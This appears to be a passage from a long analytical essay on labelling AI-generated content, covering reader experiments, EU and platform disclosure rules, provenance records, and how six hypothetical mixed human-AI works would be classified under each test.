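The label also does little to help readers tell true reports from false ones. In an earlier experiment with almost 2,000 Americans, Altay and Gilardi found that it lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. Human-written headlines wrongly given the label lost 0.12 to 0.20 points, about as much as AI-written ones. Without labels, people rated the AI versions as slightly more accurate than the human originals.

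The AI label lowered ratings by only 2.66 percentage points, while a label reading "False" lowered them by 9.33, so people don't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

### What the Commission's icon tests measured

According to the EU's code of practice, tests of its icons covered trust, how authentic the content seemed, and whether people noticed, recognised and understood the icon. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* says the basic icon performed better "across all measures" when accompanied by a word such as "modified", but the code reports significant gains only in noticeability and clarity. Neither document gives the number of participants or the size of the improvement, though according to the code the full study will be made public.

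That is decent evidence for adding a word to the icon, but it helps less in choosing the word, because people can find a label clear and still misunderstand it, as they might with "modified" on the repainted market square. A better test would show people works with known histories and ask what they thought the person and the AI had each done. Neither document reports such a result, so Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) somewhat overstates the evidence when it calls the icons "validated".

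### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Using AI and disclosing its use can have different effects. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a 2026 review of research on journalism, treats them as two separate mechanisms. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers did not generally penalise unlabelled posts that AI had altered, because they couldn't reliably tell that AI was involved.

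Disclosure often carries a penalty. In 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that admitting AI use reduced trust because people saw the work as less legitimate. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), trust fell whether or not people had already suspected AI. The research review in *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that the drop was smaller among people who viewed AI favourably.

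Schilke and Reimann measured trust in people and organisations, which may fall even when trust in the text doesn't. *LLM or Human?* describes an experiment by Rae in which an AI label left trust in the quality of the text unchanged but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. So readers of the restyled flood article might still believe what it says about the embankment but think less of the reporter who measured it.

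AI labels also affect how people respond to pictures. In a study of 565 people, identical paintings scored lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were presented as AI-generated. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with social media posts, in which labels reduced belief in the claims that AI-generated images implied. The reductions were 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect. People also said they were less likely to share the labelled posts, but these effects were smaller, at 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

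Readers' reactions to an AI label seem to depend on how much of the work a human did. Akpinar and colleagues (2026) had people judge research abstracts that disclosed different mixtures of human and AI writing. According to the summary in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), abstracts that a person wrote and AI edited got the highest ratings for clarity, while fully AI-written ones got the lowest for both quality and trust. The editing, rather than the disclosure, may explain some of the high clarity ratings. Still, the results suggest that not every mention of AI puts readers off.

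Almost all of this evidence is ratings and stated intentions from surveys. The Steam figures record what players did and show a much larger gap, but they can't separate the effect of the label from that of the game's quality. The experiments can, because people rated the same content with and without a label, and the results suggest the label explains part of the gap on Steam. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in average opinion seems too small to explain most of the gap, unless a minority of players refuse to buy any game that mentions AI.

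### Experiments that found no penalty

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told an expert AI model wrote it, some were told a human policy expert did, and some weren't told who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw either label, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded people, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they would share it.

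*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also used policy articles, but it found that labelling lowered perceived accuracy and had little other effect. The word "expert" may explain the difference, since describing the AI as expert could offset some of the doubt that a plain label creates.

*Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blogs in eleven countries, found that people didn't distrust AI-generated text when they knew where it came from. The research company MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video advertisements and found that none significantly changed brand choice, memory of the ad, liking or perceived production quality, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*.

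That last result is weaker than it sounds. If MediaScience divided its 900 respondents evenly between the four labels and a control, each group had 180 people. The experiments with social media posts found an effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and a comparison between two groups of 180 would miss a true effect of that size about half the time. The policy study had around 530 people in each group and would have missed such an effect only about one time in ten, so its null result is stronger evidence.

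No single explanation fits the mixed findings. The penalty seems most reliable when people are judging a creator's effort or honesty, or treating a picture as evidence. It seems weakest when they are weighing an argument, which they can do without knowing who made it. That would be a reason to worry more about labels on novels and photographs than on opinion columns, but these experiments were not designed to compare the three.

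### What a missing label suggests

When only some false headlines carry a fact-checker's warning, people find the unmarked false ones more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. AI labels might have the same effect.

Altay and Gilardi tested whether labelling some headlines changed how people rated the unlabelled ones, and found no significant effect in either experiment. In the second, ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The top of that range is as large as the drop in ratings caused by the label itself, so the experiment can't rule out a meaningful effect.

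*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found a more worrying result for pictures. It combined focus groups with a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe, according to CISPA, one of the German research centres involved. When AI labels were in use, people found false claims illustrated with human-made pictures more credible. They also believed true claims less when the accompanying AI pictures were labelled. Both effects would help a propagandist who puts a false caption on a real photograph.

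A missing label can also make people suspicious. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers of abstracts with no disclosure speculated about where the text came from. A disclosure stopped the speculation and made them trust the abstract more. Those readers were presumably more alert to AI than someone scrolling through headlines. An experiment lasting a few minutes also can't show which reaction will prevail after people have seen labels for years.

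In comments on the first draft of the EU code, Miotto and Helberger warn that people may take the absence of a label to mean that a human made the content. Under the AI Act this would often be a mistake, because AI text that an editor has properly checked can go unlabelled. Readers who have learned to look for labels would have more reason than before to think a person wrote it. They suggest a "quality" label describing how the publisher used AI and what it did to make sure the content was sound. Such a label could count in a checked article's favour.

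### One label or several

Miotto and Helberger welcomed the first draft's two categories, "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", which the code later dropped. They cite research in which many people wanted to know whether an image was wholly or partly AI-made.

In Altay and Gilardi's results, accuracy ratings were clearly lower when people thought AI had written the whole article than when they thought it had written a first draft. Ratings did not differ detectably between a first draft and a light polish. For readers deciding what to believe, the main distinction is therefore roughly whether a person stayed involved, and a label with three or four grades would tell them little more than one with two. Subscribers who pay for a reporter's prose might care a lot whether AI drafted an article or only polished it, but accuracy ratings wouldn't reveal that.

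*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and colleagues, 2026) compared one-line AI disclosures on news articles with longer ones. Miotto and Helberger cite this work as evidence that readers prefer detailed disclosures because they are more transparent, but may trust the article less after reading one.

The wording of the notices suggests another explanation. For light AI use, the one-line notice mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the long one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers who trusted the article less after the long notice may have been responding sensibly to news of more AI use rather than to the notice's length, in which case the short notice was misleading.

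Each extra grade of label also adds a boundary that people can dispute. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes sessions in which 11 participants designed disclosure statements for research papers. Some worried that a phrase such as "used to improve grammar" could "mask" much heavier use, and that nobody would be able to check. Medina Galán, in *AI Disclosure Semantics in Visual Design*, interviewed photographers, digital artists and other creators about the labels "AI-Generated", "AI-Assisted", "Co-created" and "Made with AI". These creators had the opposite worry, that vague terms would erase the human idea behind a work. A label like "AI-assisted" can therefore insult the artist even when a reader thinks it understates how much AI was used.

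In Altay and Gilardi's data, nearly the whole penalty falls at the top boundary, between unedited AI articles and those a person has revised. This suggests that grades would not lower the stakes by replacing one large penalty with several small ones. The publisher of an unedited chatbot article would gain most by claiming that a person had revised it, and a token edit would make that claim technically true. Regulators would also find this boundary very hard to check.

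Labels may affect how people work as well as how they describe it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts, and those who knew AI had written the text changed significantly more of it. This is observed behaviour, unlike most of the evidence about readers. After these edits, Pangram's detector no longer classed 23% of the AI-written abstracts as AI-generated, compared with 18% when the editors hadn't been told. That difference could be chance.

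Those editors were reacting to a label on the draft they received. A team from Darmstadt and Frankfurt is studying people who expect a label on their finished work, according to Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity*. The team suggests that such people worry audiences will underestimate their contribution, and so may work with AI differently. They might do more of the thinking themselves, which most supporters of labels would welcome, or just make more visible changes.

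## Six edited works put through every test

The tests often give opposite results for the same work, so someone who expects a label on their finished work first has to know which test applies. These six mixed works show how much the results can differ.

1. The rewritten article: a chatbot writes a news article about a town's flood defences, and an editor rewrites half the sentences without checking the facts.
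2. The checked article: an editor checks every fact in the same chatbot article, changes nothing and approves it, and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility.
3. The restyled essay: a doctor writes an essay about hospital waiting times, has a chatbot restyle every sentence, and checks the result before publishing it.
4. The news photograph: a newspaper uses AI to remove a passer-by from a photograph of a demonstration.
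5. The repainted picture: an image generator makes a realistic market square, and a designer repaints it by hand for ten hours. It still looks like a photograph.
6. The game: artists paint the art by hand, with AI sketches for reference, but the studio forgets to replace one AI-generated placeholder texture.

### How the tests classify them

In the table, "yes" always means the work falls on the AI side of the line. A dagger marks a test that applies only by analogy, and a question mark shows an uncertain answer. Steam's rule applies directly to the game and by analogy to the other works. The value-share row uses a 50% threshold, and the EU rows assume everyone involved is working professionally.

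| Test | Rewritten article | Checked article | Restyled essay | News photograph | Repainted picture | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial transformation†: AI origin? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes? | No |
| Value share†: mostly AI by cost? | No | No? | No | No | No | No |
| "All or virtually all"†: barred from "human-made"? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes | No? |
| Copyright Office: AI material to exclude? | Yes | Yes, all of it | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes? |
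| Steam†: AI use to disclose? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
| First version†: AI-generated? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, the placeholder |
| C2PA: what a full record shows | AI, then person | AI only | Person, then AI | Camera, then AI | AI, then person | A separate history for each file |
| EU: must the toolmaker mark it? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Unclear | Yes | Yes? |
| EU: must the publisher label it? | Yes | No | No? | Unclear | Yes | No |

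Under the value-share test, none of the six works would be labelled AI-made, including an article in which a chatbot wrote every word. The designer's ten hours cost $400 at $40 an hour, and the generated picture cost about five cents, so the human share is 99.99%. Only the result for the checked article is doubtful, because quality control doesn't count as processing under EU customs rules. If the editor's checking doesn't count either, the human share of that article is zero.

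It is unclear how the EU guidelines apply to the restyled essay, because they require a reviewer who knows the subject but don't specify whether authors can review their own work. A doctor who checks an essay about hospitals seems to qualify.

### Opposite answers for the same work

The checked article needs no label in the EU, but it is classed as AI-made under every other test that produces a result, except the one based on cost. Fact-checking counts in the article's favour only under the EU's label rule.

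A detector would probably clear the rewritten article rather than the checked one. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, the number of characters that people changed strongly predicted whether Pangram still classed an abstract as AI-generated, and the editor of the checked article changed none. If a country replaced the EU's exemption with a detector score, the checked article could need a label and the rewritten one could go without. That might suit readers who are paying for human prose, but not those deciding whether to move their furniture upstairs before a flood.

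The restyled essay would need a notice under Steam's rule but no declaration under Amazon's, so it could carry a label in a magazine that used Steam's rule and none in a bookshop that used Amazon's. The "all or virtually all" standard can deny the doctor a "human-made" claim without requiring an AI label, so it conflicts with Amazon's test less than it seems to.

The designer's ten hours determine the result for the repainted picture under the value-share test but don't affect it under the first-version test. In the EU, the label depends on how the finished picture looks. Some proposed laws work similarly. *AI Watermarking* (2026), which reviews legislation, finds ten bills that define a substantial AI modification as one that makes fake content appear real.

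The photograph is hard to classify because the European Commission (2026) generally treats removing a passer-by as insignificant, but is stricter about background edits to journalistic pictures that go beyond standard editorial practice. Removing people is not standard practice in press photography, so a newspaper would be unwise to assume the edit is insignificant.

*AI Watermarking* describes another group of bills whose test is a change in meaning, and these might exempt the photograph if the passer-by had nothing to do with the demonstration. The site that hosts the picture may also offer the photographer little guidance. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in social media feeds, cites a count in which only 9 of 40 platforms explicitly defined AI-generated content or a related concept. It notes that Adobe Stock, a picture library, distinguishes changes to the main subject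 from some object removals.

Every "yes" for the game comes from the forgotten placeholder, although the AI sketches influenced far more of its art. If the studio replaces that one texture, the game should pass every test except Valve's older wording, which would also cover art based on the sketches.

Studios do leave AI placeholders in finished games. Pearl Abyss apologised for AI-generated art in *Crimson Desert* and promised a "comprehensive audit" of the game's assets, according to Engadget's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes and promises to replace AI-generated art*. Notebookcheck reports that players had found framed paintings of people with misplaced limbs. A notice was then added to the game's Steam page, saying that AI had played a "supplementary" part in creating some 2D props.

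Once Valve has approved a game, the developer has to contact Steam Support to change the disclosure survey, and explain what changed and how a tester can find it. Valve requires developers to disclose adult content in a game's files even if players can't reach it. But its AI rule covers content that players "consume", so an AI-made placeholder that players can't reach might not count.

In the EU, the game needs no label because invented game environments aren't deepfakes. The placeholder might not need a mark either if it is very small, since the guidelines exempt icon-sized graphics.

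### Who gains, who checks and what changes the result

The next table compares how people could game each test. For customs and "made in" rules, it describes the goods those rules actually cover.

| Test | Who gains, and from what | Who holds the evidence | Who checks | Sanction | Cheapest type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial transformation | Importer, from a favoured origin | Manufacturer and importer | Customs officers | Duty owed or entry refused | Light final processing |
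| Value share | Importer, from a high local share | Importer | Customs officers | Loss of the lower duty | Extra local cost or a higher price |
| "All or virtually all" | Seller, from a "Made in USA" claim | Seller and suppliers | FTC, after the claim appears | Court judgment or civil penalty | Implying the claim |
| Copyright Office | Applicant, from a broad claim | Author | Examiner, or an opponent in court | Cancelled or disregarded registration | Leaving out the AI material |
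| Steam | Developer, from having no notice | Studio | Valve and players | No specific penalty, but bad publicity | Leaving out the AI use |
| First version | Author, from not declaring | Author | Amazon's reviewers and software | Rejection or removal of the book | Redescribing the first draft |
| C2PA | Anyone who wants a clean history | Whoever has the file or a stored copy | Platforms and viewers | Revoked certificate for a dishonest signer | Losing the record |
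| EU tests | Publisher, from having no label | Publisher and toolmaker | National authorities | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Nominal review |

In most rows, whoever gains from a classification also holds the evidence for it. Customs officers and opponents in a copyright suit can demand that evidence, but nobody outside the newspaper can easily find out whether an editor checked the flood article.

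The people who check are also short of time, as Valve's backlog of games shows. In the EU, anyone affected can complain to the authorities about a missing label, but a reader who doesn't suspect that AI wrote an article has no reason to complain.

Platforms rarely seem to rely on complaints either. Sekwenz found that about 98% of the "synthetic media" statements in the EU's moderation database described action that platforms took on their own initiative.

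### When hiding AI use pays

A person who thinks only about money gains by hiding AI use if:

gain from the false label > chance of detection × penalty

The penalty here means everything the person would lose if caught, including fines, refunds, lost future sales and the gain itself.

Suppose the studio expects to earn $50,000 from its game without an AI notice and $40,000 with one. It would gain $10,000 by not disclosing the placeholder. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $100,000, twice what the game would earn without the notice, to make disclosure more profitable. If the chance were 50%, a penalty above $20,000 would be enough.

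The studio's incentive to hide its AI use depends on the loss it expects from a label, even if the real effect is much smaller. If Tim Sweeney's "Scarlet Letter" comparison convinced the studio that a label would halve its sales, the gain from hiding would be $25,000. At a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $250,000 to deter hiding.

The formula leaves out conscience and pride, which keep many people honest even when they would gain by lying. It also applies only to lies. If a token edit can change a test's result, the new classification is technically true and there is nothing to punish. Under a 50% value-share test, the newspaper could remove the flood article's label with about five cents' worth of editing. A larger fine would make no difference, because the newspaper wouldn't be breaking the rule.

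*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a fuller model of creators who choose between avoiding AI, disclosing it and hiding it. In the model, a label makes an audience value a work less, and getting caught hiding AI lowers that value further. In one example, the platform catches 60% of hidden AI, and getting caught removes 20% of the value that would have remained after an honest label. With these figures and no fine, a creator who uses AI does better by hiding it if the label would remove more than about 23% of the work's value.

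They find that mandatory disclosure increases transparency but lowers creators' total earnings. They also find that, as AI improves, a profit-maximising platform should move from strict penalties to weaker ones and eventually to none. This is a prediction about the platform's profit, so it doesn't show that readers would be better off.

The model also has no mixed works, since each creator either uses AI or doesn't. It assumes that people wrongly accused of using AI can always clear their names on appeal, at no cost. The novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent despite producing eleven drafts, which suggests that this assumption is unrealistic. Both simplifications make enforcement look cheaper than it would be for edited works.

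### A recorded history with a simple public label

In one combined design, software would record how a work was made, as C2PA's standard allows, and the public would see only a few plain words unless they opened the record. The two flood articles could be labelled "written by AI, half rewritten by an editor" and "written by AI, facts checked by an editor". All six works could have different descriptions, which is impossible with a yes-or-no test.

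Sekwenz argues that what matters is whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content", and that judging this requires finer categories than "real" and "fake". She also wants people to be able to see which parts of their work a platform classified as AI-made and challenge the decision with evidence. A photographer could then use the record to show that AI had removed only one passer-by.

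*The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating*, a published scale from the non-profit Real Good AI, could supply the simple label. Its levels run from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full AI), and it is meant to complement records such as C2PA's. The six works would probably receive the following ratings.

| Work | REAL level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten article | 5 | AI wrote the whole document, and later editing doesn't count |
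| Checked article | 5 | The same |
| Restyled essay | 3 or 4 | Light AI editing is level 3, but AI reworded every sentence |
| News photograph | 3 | AI changed a minor part, though a change of meaning would make it 4 |
| Repainted picture | 5 | AI generated the image, and repainting probably doesn't count |
| Game | 3, or 4 if the artists traced the sketches | The highest-rated component decides |

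Three of the six works get the top level, so readers couldn't tell from the number alone that an editor had checked one article or that a designer had spent ten hours on the picture. The highest-component rule is also harsh on games. In the proposal's example, a game with human-written code and human-made models gets level 4 because AI generated the background music. A short description seems better than a number, although a number is easier to search for and doesn't need translating.

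Newspapers could start keeping histories without new technology. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) audited about 250,000 articles, and a detector flagged roughly 9% of the recent ones as partly or wholly AI-generated. The paper suggests that reporters log their AI use as they write, that outside contributors declare theirs, and that newspapers publish which uses they allow and which of those must be disclosed.

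The best objection to this design, as to C2PA's voluntary records, is that people with the most to hide can avoid keeping a record, so most of the labels will go to honest people. Many tools don't help identify AI content either. *What Counts as AI-Generated?* cites an audit of 50 generative AI systems that found invisible watermarks in only eight, although the audit was done before the EU's marking duty began.

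Privacy is a problem too. A reporter's chat log could contain the name of a confidential source, and an editing history shows when someone works and every sentence they deleted. The European Commission's guidelines say that marking should concern how content was made, not who made it, and that toolmakers shouldn't process information about the creator for that purpose. The creator could keep the full history and show it only in a dispute, which would protect privacy but leave the public label largely unchecked.

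Documentation also takes more effort for small producers than for large ones. An illustrator who sells 200 pictures a year and spends five minutes documenting each one spends about 17 hours a year on it, while a large publisher can automate most of the work. The newspaper audit found particularly high AI use at smaller local papers, which presumably have the fewest staff to keep logs.

Another proposal would replace most of the history with a signature. *Article 50 Needs a Verifiable “Who”*, a post on a European Commission forum by the makers of a signing service called RealStamp, says the aim should be "Accountability, not purity". A named person would sign each work, whether or not AI had made it. This is easier than keeping a history, and it gives readers someone to blame if the flood article is wrong. But a person could sign any of the six works, so the signature wouldn't show readers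 what AI did. It also wouldn't suit people who publish anonymously for their safety.

### A presumption of AI origin that records can rebut

A stricter rule would treat a work as AI-made unless its maker could show otherwise. The legal scholar Tianxiang He (2026) similarly argues that copyright claimants should have to establish human authorship before they receive protection, because labelling duties leave regulators playing "Whack-A-Mole" with undisclosed AI works after publication.

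The argument for a presumption is that it makes the person with the evidence produce it. The same argument supports a French bill on AI companies, which is backed by CEPIC, a body that represents picture agencies. Under the bill, courts would presume that an AI system had used a protected work once the copyright holder brought credible indications that it had. The company could then use its records to prove otherwise (Dreyfus, 2026).

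The bill is only a loose model for labels, because it would burden companies that have technical records of their training data, while a presumption about edited works would often burden individuals who have kept no records.

The newspaper could rebut the presumption by showing the original camera file for its photograph, and the game's artists probably have layered painting files to show. The doctor would need a copy of the essay from before the restyling, which many people would have overwritten. The designer's files would prove ten hours of painting but also confirm that the picture began with AI. The presumption is correct for the two flood articles, so there would be nothing to rebut.

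This design fails most badly when an honest person has no records and a dishonest person has faked some. A chatbot can produce early drafts as easily as a final one, so a folder of drafts proves less than it used to. O'Connor Mertens's drafts didn't persuade her agent, and a presumption would have given the agent's doubts legal force. The Leiden Law Blog article warns that proving a human made a work may get harder as people start to suspect everything, and compares this to filling in a captcha.

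Requiring some evidence before the presumption applies, as the French bill does, would greatly reduce the burden on honest people. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 works a year, 80,000 of them made without AI, and gathering records takes 15 minutes per work. If everyone must rebut the presumption, the makers of those 80,000 works spend 20,000 hours proving that they did nothing wrong. If only works flagged by a detector need records, and it wrongly flags 1% of those made without AI, the makers of those 800 works spend 200 hours. However, the shop would miss some AI works.

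Even then, a work whose maker has no records should probably carry a label such as "origin not documented", because missing records are weak evidence that a machine made it.

### A strict test reserved for "human-made" claims

The remaining design applies a strict test only to people who choose to advertise their work as human-made. They would need evidence for the claim, as sellers do for "Made in USA". This avoids the worst problem with a presumption, because a novelist without records could still publish the book but couldn't advertise it as human-made.

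According to Daily AI News' *Really, you made this without AI?*, a scheme called Not by AI offers badges for works that are at least 90% human-made but doesn't verify the claim. It also isn't obvious what the 90% should measure. If the generator took 20 seconds and a person then painted over half of the picture's surface, the repainted picture is over 99.9% human-made by time but only 50% by area. Under a rule based on function, like the FTC's, it wouldn't qualify for the badge if it still depended on the AI's composition.

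The game is harder to judge. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asks whether discussing an idea with a chatbot "before executing it manually" counts as using AI, according to AIChief. He compares "human-made" with "organic", which rests on clear regulation. A regulator would have to decide whether AI sketches are more like an ingredient or a conversation. They seem more like an ingredient if the artists copied their compositions than if the artists only borrowed a mood.

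Even the news photograph might fail a strict test before anyone removed the passer-by. Kaptur points out that phones routinely smooth skin and replace skies, and sometimes swap faces, without the user asking. A photographer could therefore wrongly claim, in good faith, that a picture was free of AI.

Daily AI News also describes Proof I Did It, which stores certificates for verified creators on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. But a certificate is only as reliable as the check behind it. Careful checks cost money, and a fee that is trivial for a large publisher could keep a poet from certifying a pamphlet that sells forty copies. A regulator could reduce that cost by letting small creators sign a declaration and inspecting a random sample of them, though those selected would still have to show their drafts.

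The most serious objection is that this design does nothing about works that carry no claim. The newspaper could publish the rewritten flood article with no label and no fact-check and break no rule. If the badge became popular, readers might also assume that everything without one was AI-made. Creators who couldn't afford the badge, or didn't want to show anyone their drafts, would then face much the same suspicion as under a presumption of AI origin, but with no procedure for clearing their names.
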